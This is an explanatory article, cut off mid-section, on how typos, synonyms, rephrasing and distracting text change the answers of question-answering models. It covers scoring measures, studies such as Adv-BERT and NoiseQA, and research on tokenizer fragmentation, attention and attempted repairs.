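# How typos, synonyms, rephrasing and distracting text change the answers of question-answering models

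## What does it mean to test a question-answering model by changing its input?

Question answering is the task of answering questions written in ordinary language. Researchers test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it answers correctly. Each question appears in the benchmark in only one wording. But people who use these models misspell words, use synonyms, rephrase sentences and paste in irrelevant text, and a score on one clean wording does not measure how well the model handles these changes.

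Researchers therefore make small, deliberate changes to the question or its context, called *perturbations*, to see whether the answer changes. A perturbation is *meaning-preserving* if a careful human reader would still give the same answer. If a model's answer changes under such a perturbation, something other than the meaning caused the change.

### Three forms of the task

In *extractive question answering*, the model receives a question and a passage and answers by marking a span of words in the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions about them and highlight the answers. The resulting Stanford Question Answering Dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs. The researchers urged the workers to avoid the paragraph's own words, so question and passage often differ in form. In a sample of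 192 examples, 33.3% required the reader to connect synonyms, and in 64.1% the question had a different syntactic structure from the sentence with the answer. The paper's simple statistical model did worse as the two structures differed more, while human accuracy stayed level. A perturbation turns this comparison into an experiment, because the tester varies the form of a single question instead of comparing different questions.

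Multiple-choice questions come with a short list of options and usually no passage. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions with four options each in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Many of the questions come from practice material for exams. For example, one question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. Researchers still use MMLU, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the archived answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 of its questions.

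In the free-answer form, the model gets only the question and answers in its own words. This form is the closest to how people use chat systems and the hardest to mark. A second language model often marks the answers. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), the marker receives the question, a reference answer and the reply, and must return "yes" or "no". For factual questions, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third mark, "not attempted". The marker can make mistakes, so some apparent changes in a free answer may be changes in the marking.

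### How the models read and answer

Most language models read text as *subword tokens*, pieces of words that the model treats as single units. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) describes one way to choose these pieces. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new symbol, so common words end up whole while rare ones stay split. A misspelled word is rare, so it usually splits into more and rarer pieces. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), one widely used tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) divides "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and a third s at the end of the word becomes a separate token. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be affected more by such noise than those with smaller pieces, because a single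 typo ("doctro" for "doctor") replaces a familiar unit with unfamiliar ones.

BERT, the model behind much of the early work on perturbations, answers by pointing. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pack the question and the passage into one sequence of tokens with a separator between them. The network turns each token $i$ into a vector $T_i$, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. For the SQuAD task they add only two more vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, which the model learns from the training questions. The probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

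$$P_i = \frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}},$$

and the end has a formula of the same shape. A span from $i$ to $j$ gets the score $S\cdot T_i + E\cdot T_j$, with the condition that $j$ does not come before $i$, and the span with the highest score is the answer. BERT used in this way can only return a piece of the passage. And since every $T_i$ depends on the whole sequence, a typo in the question can shift the score of every span.

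A generative model, the kind used in today's chat systems, computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, appends one token, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. For a multiple-choice question, one token can be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues end the prompt with "Answer:", compare the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", and take the highest. When a generative model writes a free answer, it either always appends the most probable token, which testers call deterministic decoding, or draws each token at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the answer can change between two runs of the same question.

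### One question under four changes

One of the sample passages in SQuAD defines precipitation as a "product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity", then lists drizzle, rain, sleet and other forms. A crowdworker asked, "What causes precipitation to fall?" The answer is "gravity". The four changes below are made up for illustration.

| Change | What the model receives |
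|---|---|
| None | What causes precipitation to fall? |
| Typo | What causes precipitaiton to fall? |
| Synonym | What causes precipitation to descend? |
| Changed syntax | By what is precipitation caused to fall? |
| Distractor | The original question, and one more sentence in the passage: "Strong competition causes umbrella prices to fall." |

A typo must leave the word recognisable and must not turn it into a different word. One wrong letter turns "fall" into "fail", which changes the question even for a careful reader. If the tester also puts typos in the passage, the answer text there must be left correctly spelled, because a model that copied "gravtiy" exactly would be marked wrong.

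A synonym has to keep the word's sense in the sentence. A thesaurus also offers "decrease" for "fall", but "What causes precipitation to decrease?" is a question about dry weather. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) took synonyms automatically from WordNet, a lexical database. One of their examples changes "precious stone" to "valued rock". They warn that word-level changes can alter the meaning and that testers must check them. Replacing "fall" with "descend" in the weather question also removes a word that the question shared with the passage, which has "falls". A model that finds answers by matching words loses a clue, though a human reader hardly notices the change.

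A change to a question's syntax must preserve the relation between its parts. "What does falling precipitation cause?" reuses nearly every word of the original question, but its answer is an effect, such as floods, rather than a cause. In practice, many studies change words and structure together and call the result a *paraphrase*, a rewording of a whole question that keeps its meaning.

A *distractor* is text added to the passage that does not affect the correct answer. (The term also has a separate meaning, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question.) All the original sentences stay in the passage, and the added text must not supply a second acceptable answer. For example, "Cold air causes precipitation to fall faster" would be a poor distractor because some markers might accept "cold air" as an answer.

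Jia and Liang (2017) set two general conditions in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A human must still judge the stated answer correct for the changed input, and the changed input must be close to the original. For multiple-choice questions, this means leaving the options unchanged. The software library *perturber* (Tran, 2026) has 68 perturbations that change only the question and keep the options and correct answer byte-for-byte identical, so any effect must appear as a change in which option the model ranks highest.

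Whether the first condition holds is a matter for checking, and the checks have limits. Tran had a language model judge pairs of original and changed texts. It found the same meaning in every pair that differed in formatting, but in only 74% of those with changes to words, a group that takes in typos and dropped words as well as synonyms. Faghih and colleagues went further with their paraphrases. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original, asked a language model whether the two questions sought exactly the same information, and ran a second program to test whether each question implied the other. Human annotators then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. That is careful work, and it still leaves room for a few questions in a hundred that changed their meaning, which matters when the effect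 under study is itself a few points. (A stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions.)

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can respond wrongly to a perturbation in two opposite ways. *Oversensitivity* is changing the answer when the meaning has not changed. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases expose this fault. *Overstability* is treating two texts as the same when their meanings differ. If a model answers the weather question with "strong competition", it has treated a sentence about umbrella prices as if it were about rain. Jia and Liang's experiment with added sentences introduced the contrast between the two faults to reading comprehension.

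Negating a question, like adding a distractor, can reveal overstability. Moradi and Samwald also insert "not" into "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" This changes the question's meaning, so the answer should change, and a model that still answers "Mars" has failed.

Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of success on the other. A program that only looks for "causes" and "to fall" close together would seem robust to someone who tested it only with typos like the one in "precipitation", because those typos would not affect it. But it would return the umbrella sentence's answer every time.

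### Random changes and adversarial search

The tester also needs a way to choose among the many possible changes. Moradi and Samwald's program makes random changes, such as swapping two letters in a randomly chosen word, without consulting the model under test. An *adversarial search* instead tries many changes on the model and keeps the one that does the most harm. Random changes estimate how well the model handles ordinary noise, provided that they resemble what people really type, while a search estimates how badly the model can do on the worst input those changes can produce. Moradi and Samwald prefer random changes for most purposes because worst cases are rare in real use. That argument is sound for accidental errors, but it does not cover an opponent who can try many inputs, or a service with so many users that some will enter the harmful wording by chance.

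A measured drop in accuracy means little unless one knows how the tester chose the perturbation. Random and deliberately chosen perturbations can have very different effects, even when the method of choosing takes little computation. In *Adv-BERT*, BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews and got 92.9% right on clean text. One typo in a random word lowered this to 86.1%. One typo in the word to which the model's output was most sensitive lowered it to 69.0%, and one in the word to which it was least sensitive lowered it to 91.7%. The drop ranged from about 1 point to about 24, although the typo was the same size each time and the method chose where to put it without trying out alternatives.

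### The measures

For extractive answers there are two standard scores, both from Rajpurkar and colleagues. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of answers that equal a reference answer, after the scoring program has removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If $\hat a_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $R_i$ the set of reference answers, then over $N$ questions

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{r\in R_i}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = r],$$

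where the bracket with the bold 1 counts as 1 if the two strings are equal and as 0 if they are not. *F1* gives part marks for overlap. Let $p$ be the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and $q$ the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

For both exact match (EM) and F1, a question's score is the highest value over its reference answers, and the model's score is the average over all questions. If the reference is "gravity", the answer "under gravity" gets an EM of 0. Its F1 is 0.67, because half of the answer's words are in the reference ($p = 1/2$) and all of the reference's words are in the answer ($q = 1$).

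When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people against other people's answers, they got an F1 of 86.8% but an exact match (EM) score of only 77.0%. The answers differed mostly because one person had included a word or two that another had left out. So if a perturbation changes a model's answer from "gravity" to "under gravity", the model loses all EM credit for that question, although the answer is still right.

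The other measures need only a mark of right or wrong. Suppose that a perturbation turns $L$ right answers wrong and $G$ wrong answers right. A *flip* is a change between right and wrong in either direction. With $A_0$ for the accuracy before the perturbation and $A_1$ for the accuracy after it,

$$\text{mean drop} = A_0 - A_1 = \frac{L-G}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{L+G}{N}.$$

Some papers, such as *TokSuite*, divide the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, so they report a fall from 80% to 76% as a 5% drop rather than a 4-point drop. Headline figures also tend to be maximums. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests many models under many perturbations, reports that scores on widely used benchmarks fell by "up to" about 21%, but most of the drops could still be small.

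Papers also define flip rates differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right between a model and a compressed copy of it, and finds many of these changes even where accuracy hardly moves. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) counts every change of answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Under this broader definition, models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of perturbation, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8, because the first switched more often between wrong answers.

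A flip rate also needs a baseline. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and, as a control, asked the same models the same questions again in the original order. For closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface, repeating the question changed the answers about as often as reordering the options did. Reordering changed answers clearly more often for only one of these models, gpt-6-luna. Without the control, every change would have looked like an effect of order. Faghih and colleagues reduce this background variation by using deterministic decoding.

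The last measure is for several variants of each question. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every tested variant. Write $c_{ij} = 1$ if the answer to variant $j$ of question $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, with $j = 0$ for the original wording. For $k$ variants besides the original,

$$W_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=0}^{k} c_{ij}.$$

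One wrong answer makes the whole product zero, so the question counts only if the model gets every version right.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions, first in their original wording and then after a rewording.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
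| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

After the rewording, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, a mean drop of 4 points. The model loses 90 right answers and gains 50, so 140 answers flip between right and wrong, a flip rate of 14%. The drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 40 right answers. For someone who relies on a right answer to one particular question, the relevant figure is 11.25%, because 90 of the 800 answers that were right became wrong.

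Rewording can turn a wrong answer into a right one, either because the original wording got in the model's way or because the model guessed correctly the second time. In one case from *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a model picked the correct option on electric charge only after its wording was changed from "charge of -3" to "negative three charge". But if the invented questions had four options each, and the model guessed afresh on the 200 it had missed, it would get about 50 of them right, so gains alone don't prove that it had hidden knowledge.

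Published results show the same pattern as the invented numbers. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words in a set of science questions barely changed the accuracy of any model tested, though around fifty of each model's answers changed. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original question with its most frequent result over the paraphrases. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy was 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% using the most frequent results, but the two results differed on 13.9% of the questions. Some of these differences will be between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which are not flips in the strict sense. The study's 13 models are also no longer the newest, so the figures are better evidence that average accuracy can hide changes than of how many changes a current model would show.

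Now let there be five rewordings, and suppose that each of them breaks 10% of the right answers, independently of the others. The chance that a right answer survives all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

About 472 of the 800 right answers stay right under all five rewordings, so worst-case accuracy is 47%. Average accuracy over the five rewordings would still be at least 72%. With ten rewordings, only 35% of the 800 answers would stay right. A worst-case figure therefore cannot be interpreted without the number of variants, and figures from studies that use different numbers of variants cannot be compared.

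Independence is a strong assumption, however. The share of answers that survived all five rewordings would be 90% if every rewording broke the same answers, but only 50% if each broke a different tenth. Real failures seem to lie between independence and complete overlap. In one row of results from *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of paraphrases and factual questions, 84 questions (34.0%) failed under a single paraphrase and 182 (73.7%) failed under at least one of five. If each paraphrase had independently had a 34% chance of causing a failure, 87.5% of questions would have failed at least once. Some questions therefore fail under many wordings and others under few or none, so a tester who adds more paraphrases will find new failures, but fewer than the simple power law predicts.

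## What do typing errors do to the answers?

### One typo in a question to BERT

In early tests, typing errors greatly lowered BERT's scores. *Adv-BERT* tested the model on SQuAD with a single typo in each question and the passage unchanged. BERT's F1 was 88.2 on clean questions. It fell to 60.5 when the typo was in a random word, 45.9 when it was in the word to which the model's output was most sensitive, and 67.6 when it was in the word to which the output was least sensitive.

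An ordinary slip of the finger probably does much less damage than that. Although the program chose the word without trying out alternatives, it tried several misspellings of that word, with letters added, dropped, swapped or replaced by neighbours on the keyboard, and stopped as soon as one changed the model's output. Even the figure for random words therefore includes the effect of a small adversarial search. The search also succeeds more easily on SQuAD than on film reviews, because a review has only two possible labels, whereas a passage has many possible spans, and even a shift from "gravity" to "under gravity" counts as a changed output. The scores fit this explanation. With the typo in the least sensitive word, exact match fell by 38.6 points and F1 by only 20.6, so many of the new answers must have overlapped with the right one.

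Ten people who saw film-review sentences for three seconds each noticed the typo in only 16 to 20 percent of the sentences that contained a single one. They were worst at spotting the typos that harmed BERT most. A misspelled "it", for example, stands out to people because the word is so familiar, but had little effect on BERT.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, changed the passage instead of the question, on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with Wikipedia text as passages. They compared three kinds of change and kept the answer itself intact each time:

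- They replaced 25% of the characters with Unicode characters that look the same on a screen but have different codes, as a Cyrillic "a" does.
- They replaced 25% of the words with the nearest word in a table of word vectors, which turned "forces" into "troops" in a passage on physics.
- They had a translation program paraphrase every sentence that did not hold the answer.

Readers then checked 100 changed passages from SQuAD. They could not tell the passages with substitute characters from the originals. They found the meaning intact in 83% of the paraphrased passages and 65% of those with substitute words. Yet models trained on clean text made the most errors on passages with substitute characters and the fewest on paraphrases. People don't type a Cyrillic "a" into English text by accident, so this result doesn't measure the effect of typos, but it shows that a model can fail on text that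 looks unchanged to a human reader. *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021) found that errors from changed characters were also the easiest to reduce by training, and that substitute words led to more high-confidence errors.

The plain paraphrases hardly raised the number of errors, so Wu and colleagues looked for the five words in each passage that mattered most to the model's answer and barred the paraphrasing program from using them. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55. However, this method can remove information needed to answer the question. For example, one question was which player led the Broncos, an American football team, with 105 receptions. The answer in the original passage was Demaryius Thomas, but the paraphrase mentions him without his 105 receptions. The model named another player, and a careful reader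 could not have answered from the paraphrase either.

### Questions that people typed and spoke

In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) studied errors closer to those that people and their devices make. They altered 1,190 questions from SQuAD but left the passages unchanged, since a user types only the question. For one set, a program gave each word a 25% chance of a typo, which replaced a random letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard. For another, three people retyped the questions. The typists could see the original, so that they would not misspell unfamiliar names, but they could not see their own typing and so could not correct it. For two more sets, a synthetic or human voice read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them. The table gives F1 for BERT and for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. The word error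 rate measures how far the words differ from those of the original question.

| Questions | Word error rate | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Typos from a program | 24% | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Retyped by people | 7% | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Synthetic voice | 17% | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Human voice | 31% | 67.1 | 73.6 |

BERT's score fell by 11.0 points with the program's typos and by 2.8 points with people's. Most of that gap arises because the program misspelled about a quarter of the words, while people misspelled 7 to 9%, depending on how one counts. The program's errors were also somewhat more harmful. For example, it changed a question about a Lama to "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?", misspelling the one word that identifies the subject. A person typed the same question as "WHat has a Lama determied to do?"

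The small loss from retyping is also an average over all the questions, and only 51.6% of them changed when retyped. If BERT lost nothing on the unchanged questions, it lost about 5.5 points on the others. It lost a similar 6.1 points in another of the study's tests, which replaced at least one word in every question with a common misspelling from a Wikipedia list. So ordinary typing errors lower BERT's F1 by a few points, much less than the 27.7 points that *Adv-BERT* reports for one typo in a random word. The search over misspellings is the most likely reason for the difference.

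The effect of typos also depends on which words they are in. BERT's score fell by 6.7 points when every function word (conjunctions, pronouns and articles) had a typo, and by 11.7 points when every noun and adjective had one. The 6.7-point drop is a little surprising, because a reader hardly needs function words to find the answer.

RoBERTa scored almost the same as BERT on clean questions but lost less under every kind of noise, so a buyer cannot judge from clean scores which of two models copes better with typos. BiDAF, an older reading model in the same comparison, lost 14.2 points to the program's typos, more than BERT, even though it builds its representation of a word partly from single characters, which might be expected to limit the effect of a wrong letter.

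Speech recognition did the most harm, but the reading model was only partly responsible. One recording turned "Panthers defense players" into "Santa's defense players", which would make the question unclear to any reader. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in writing but wrongly after speech recognition. In 28% the transcript made no sense, in 12% it contained a name that nobody had said, and in 10% it had lost a name. In 14% the words were all correct and only the punctuation was missing. Speech recognisers usually leave punctuation out, and removing only the punctuation from the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. The study's simplest repair addressed this oversensitivity by adding a question mark to the end of every transcript, which recovered 6.5 of the 17.5 points that BERT had lost with human voices.

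The other repairs helped less. An ordinary spellchecker recovered 1.4 points on the retyped questions, about half of the loss. Ravichander and colleagues also tried correcting questions against the passage. If a noun or adjective in the question did not occur in the passage, their program replaced it with the most similar word that did, provided that the two were close enough in spelling. This gained 0.8 points on retyped questions and nothing on spoken ones, where the wrong words are usually spelled correctly.

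### From a misspelled word to a wrong answer

Generative models still lose accuracy to typos, despite having a much larger vocabulary and far more training text than BERT. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, give the most detailed account so far of how this happens. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (practical knowledge of everyday objects), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). A program created typos by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, it inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text but leave its words intact.

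With typos in 10% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% under keyboard noise and to 56.9% under swapped letters. With fillers instead of typos, its accuracy was 84.0%. On BoolQ, typos lowered the same model's accuracy by only 7 or 8 points. With typos in 30% of the words, average accuracy across all models and benchmarks fell from 74% to below 40%.

Typing errors change answers in part because the tokenizer splits misspelled words into more and rarer tokens. In a film review from *Adv-BERT*, "inspird" became "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which is related in meaning to "inspired". Zhu and colleagues call this fragmentation and measure it as the number of new tokens divided by the number in the clean text.

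The next step concerns attention. In each layer of the network, every token collects information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The weights of one token add up to one, so whatever goes to one place is missing in another. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is the set of tokens that come from misspelled words, then the share of attention that goes to the fragments is

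$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in C} a_{ij},$$

averaged over the layers. The fillers never got more than 2.5% of the attention. With swapped letters in 10% of the words, the fragments got 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, 12% in Mistral-7B, 19% in Gemma-2-9B and 31% in Qwen3.5-9B. In one mathematics problem, keyboard noise raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and in four middle layers of Llama the fragments took 67% of the attention. The model's answer changed from 14, which was right, to 4, a number it had copied from the text.

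Zhu and colleagues call this "attention diversion" and describe the fragments' share of attention as disproportionate. That description fits Qwen better than Llama, whose 10% is about what one would expect if a tenth of the words drew a tenth of the attention. The amount of diverted attention also doesn't predict how far accuracy falls. In Llama, the fragments got less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but accuracy fell several times as far on GSM8K.

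### Is it the fragments or the extra length?

Typos make a text longer in tokens, and the extra length could itself make answers worse. To separate the effect of typos from that of length, the study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems, each in several versions of nearly equal length.

| Version | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
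| Neutral extra words | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

The results of this control are too weak to support the abstract's statement that it confirms fragmentation, not length, as the cause of the loss. Keyboard noise did worse than neutral padding by only 2 points (ten problems out of 500). Swapped letters did better than padding, even though they caused as much fragmentation as keyboard noise. The paper acknowledges that the result for swapped letters does not fit its explanation.

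The control looks even weaker when compared with the paper's other experiments. With the same nominal 10% of keyboard noise, the same model's accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 69.8% to 51.8% in the main experiment, from 69.4% to 64.2% in this one, and from 80% to 42% in a further run on 100 problems. The samples, the prompts or the programs that made the typos must have differed between these runs, and that had a far larger effect than the 2-point difference between noise and padding.

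A regression over 4,160 answers that were right on clean text provides better evidence. Of the four signals that Zhu and colleagues measured, fragmentation best predicted whether an answer would become wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after a correction for length. But the regression pools texts with typos in 5% to 30% of their words, and texts with more typos have more fragments, so part of the effect may come simply from the number of typos.

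In a test with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the number of fragments alone did not determine how much accuracy fell. Character confusions typical of scanning software split words into more fragments than swapped letters did, but they lowered the model's GSM8K score by 4 points, compared with 16 for swapped letters. Sound-alike words, like those a speech recogniser might produce, created no fragments and lowered the score by about 2 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragments do harm when the model has rarely seen them. With 100 questions per benchmark, the smaller differences mean little, but another possible explanation for the 16-point drop is the numbers in the problems.

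Fragmentation cannot be the only cause, because typos also affect models that read single characters and so have no larger tokens to break. BiDAF did worse on text with typos although it reads characters. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on children's stories without typos, using one character per token. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. When every word of a story had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on the clean story. Both versions were split into tokens the same way, so the unfamiliar spelling alone had disturbed the model's internal state.

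### Restoring attention and content separately

The most original experiment of Zhu and colleagues intervenes inside the model. They ran each model on a clean problem and on the same problem with swapped letters, and matched the tokens of the two versions. In the run with typos they then restored one of two things, or both. Restoring attention means that the model distributes its attention over the text as it did in the clean run. Restoring content means that the vectors of the fragments give way to those of the correct tokens. The measure is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back,

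$$R = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{typos}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{typos}}}.$$

The table gives $R$ for 100 GSM8K problems per model. A negative value means that the restoration made things worse.

| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to typos (points) | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
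| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

For Llama, restoring both recovered 24 of the 34 lost points. Restoring attention alone lost another 14 points because the model then attended strongly to the right positions, which held the wrong tokens. This suggests that attention isn't the whole problem. A cruder intervention, weakening the attention to unusual tokens, also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by up to 31 points. The models evidently use these fragments to work out what the word was.

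The intervals around these figures are wide. For Llama, the interval for the gain from restoring both clean attention and clean tokens runs from 41% to 103%. For Qwen, which had lost little to begin with, it runs from −300% to +18%. Some recovery was arguably inevitable, because a model with both restored is close to having read the clean text. The harm from restoring attention alone is more informative, and it is statistically significant in three of the four models.

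### Repairs that mostly failed

If a typo damages both the model's input and its attention, an obvious remedy is to correct the text before the model processes it. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and report each result as a percentage of the accuracy lost to typos. The loss on BoolQ was only 7 to 10 points, so even small changes in accuracy there become large percentages. The table converts the results into percentage points of accuracy, for text with typos in 10% of the words.

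| Remedy | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that warns of typos | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| The model rewrites the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model rewrites it | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spellchecker made a difference of a few questions in 100. It did worse on swapped letters, where it often picked a real but wrong word. The sharp drop on BoolQ in the third row happened because the small model rewrote the passage and lost the facts needed to answer the question. The larger model avoided this, but it helped in only one of four conditions.

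The researchers then built a program to find the corrupted words and correct only those. It found most of them, and counting a word's fragments worked nearly as well as the full method. But it restored the right word only 67 to 70% of the time, and 22 to 25% of its repairs were false. It brought no significant gain in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark. A confident wrong correction can do more harm than a typo, since the typo's fragments at least show that something is wrong. A spellchecker did better in *NoiseQA*, where people had made the typos, each question had fewer of them, and the questions involved no arithmetic. Spellcheckers may therefore still help ordinary users, despite the failure on GSM8K.

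Thinking step by step did not remove the problem either. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, solved 42% of clean GSM8K problems when it had to answer at once and 90% when it could reason in writing. Swapped letters lowered its accuracy with written reasoning to 70%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, has built-in reasoning that can be turned off. Keyboard noise lowered its average accuracy over the four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it.

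The results suggest that reasoning gave GPT-5.4 no reliable protection against typing errors. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning amplifies the damage by passing early errors on through more steps, but their sample is too small to be sure. They tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per benchmark, and the losses with and without reasoning differed by about 22 questions out of 400. Most of that difference arose on HellaSwag and BoolQ, and on PIQA the model lost less with reasoning than without it. Accuracy can vary considerably by chance on 100 questions. For example, when GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K questions at once, its accuracy rose from 42% to 50% with keyboard noise.

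### Typos that change the question

The answers to many GSM8K problems depend on the exact numbers in them. If a program swaps the digits in "14 apples", the problem is now about 41 apples. A model that computes with 41 is correct, but the scoring still uses the answer for 14. Because the swap changes the problem's meaning, the resulting loss in accuracy doesn't measure robustness.

Zhu and colleagues' own data support this objection. They examined 237 GSM8K answers that were right on clean text and tested what predicted a wrong answer after letters or digits had changed places. Of these answers, 77% became wrong when the change affected a numeral, compared with 33% when it did not. Neither the share of corrupted tokens nor the attention they received significantly improved the prediction. The researchers treat a numeral as the extreme case of evidence that the model cannot recover from elsewhere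 in the text. They point out that no repair program can find the error because the altered numeral is also valid, but no human reader could find it either.

The objection also makes sense of a pattern across their tables. On BoolQ, swapped letters did slightly less harm than keyboard noise, with average losses over the four small models of 7 and 9 points. On GSM8K they did almost twice as much, 24 points against 13. In stronger models the contrast is sharper:

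| Model | Loss on GSM8K, keyboard noise | Loss on GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 point | 13 points |
| GPT-4o | 4 points | 18 points |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 4 points | 15 points |

One would expect this if strong models understand most misspelled words but fail when digits are swapped. It doesn't prove that explanation, since swapped letters may also produce stranger fragments. A test on mathematics problems containing an irrelevant sentence does not settle the question either. Typos in the relevant part lowered the four small models' scores by 21 points and typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5, but the relevant part also contains the numbers needed for the answer. The study's Chinese test has a similar flaw. Its "keyboard noise" replaced a Chinese character with one that has a nearby code number and is generally unrelated, so much of the 30-point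 loss may have come from problems that no longer made sense.

Even when no numeral is damaged, typing errors turn 33% of right answers into wrong ones. That is still a large loss, so damaged numerals explain only part of the drop. How much they explain depends on how often the errors hit numerals. If this happened in a quarter of the problems, to use an invented figure, 44% of right answers would become wrong overall, and sparing the numerals would reduce this to 33%.

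### Why 5% of typos can cost 7 points in one study and 10% cost 2 in another

The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much a few typos matter. Suresh and colleagues added one-letter typos to MMLU questions but not to the instructions. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. Most of the reasoning model's written thoughts suggested that it had detected the typos.

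Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models on seven kinds of task in French. They left out apostrophes, removed accents, or replaced letters with neighbours on the French keyboard (typos). At the higher of two intensities (typos in 10% of the words), the models' scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points, averaged over the three kinds of edit. Typos lowered scores the most. Each kind of edit made up a third of the test, so typos alone cannot have lowered scores by more than about 2 to 5 points, unless the other edits raised them.

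The strength of the models does not explain the difference. The weakest in the French study, Gemma-3-4B, answered 62% of the original questions correctly, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and lost only 1.3 points. The designs differ in several ways that do matter:

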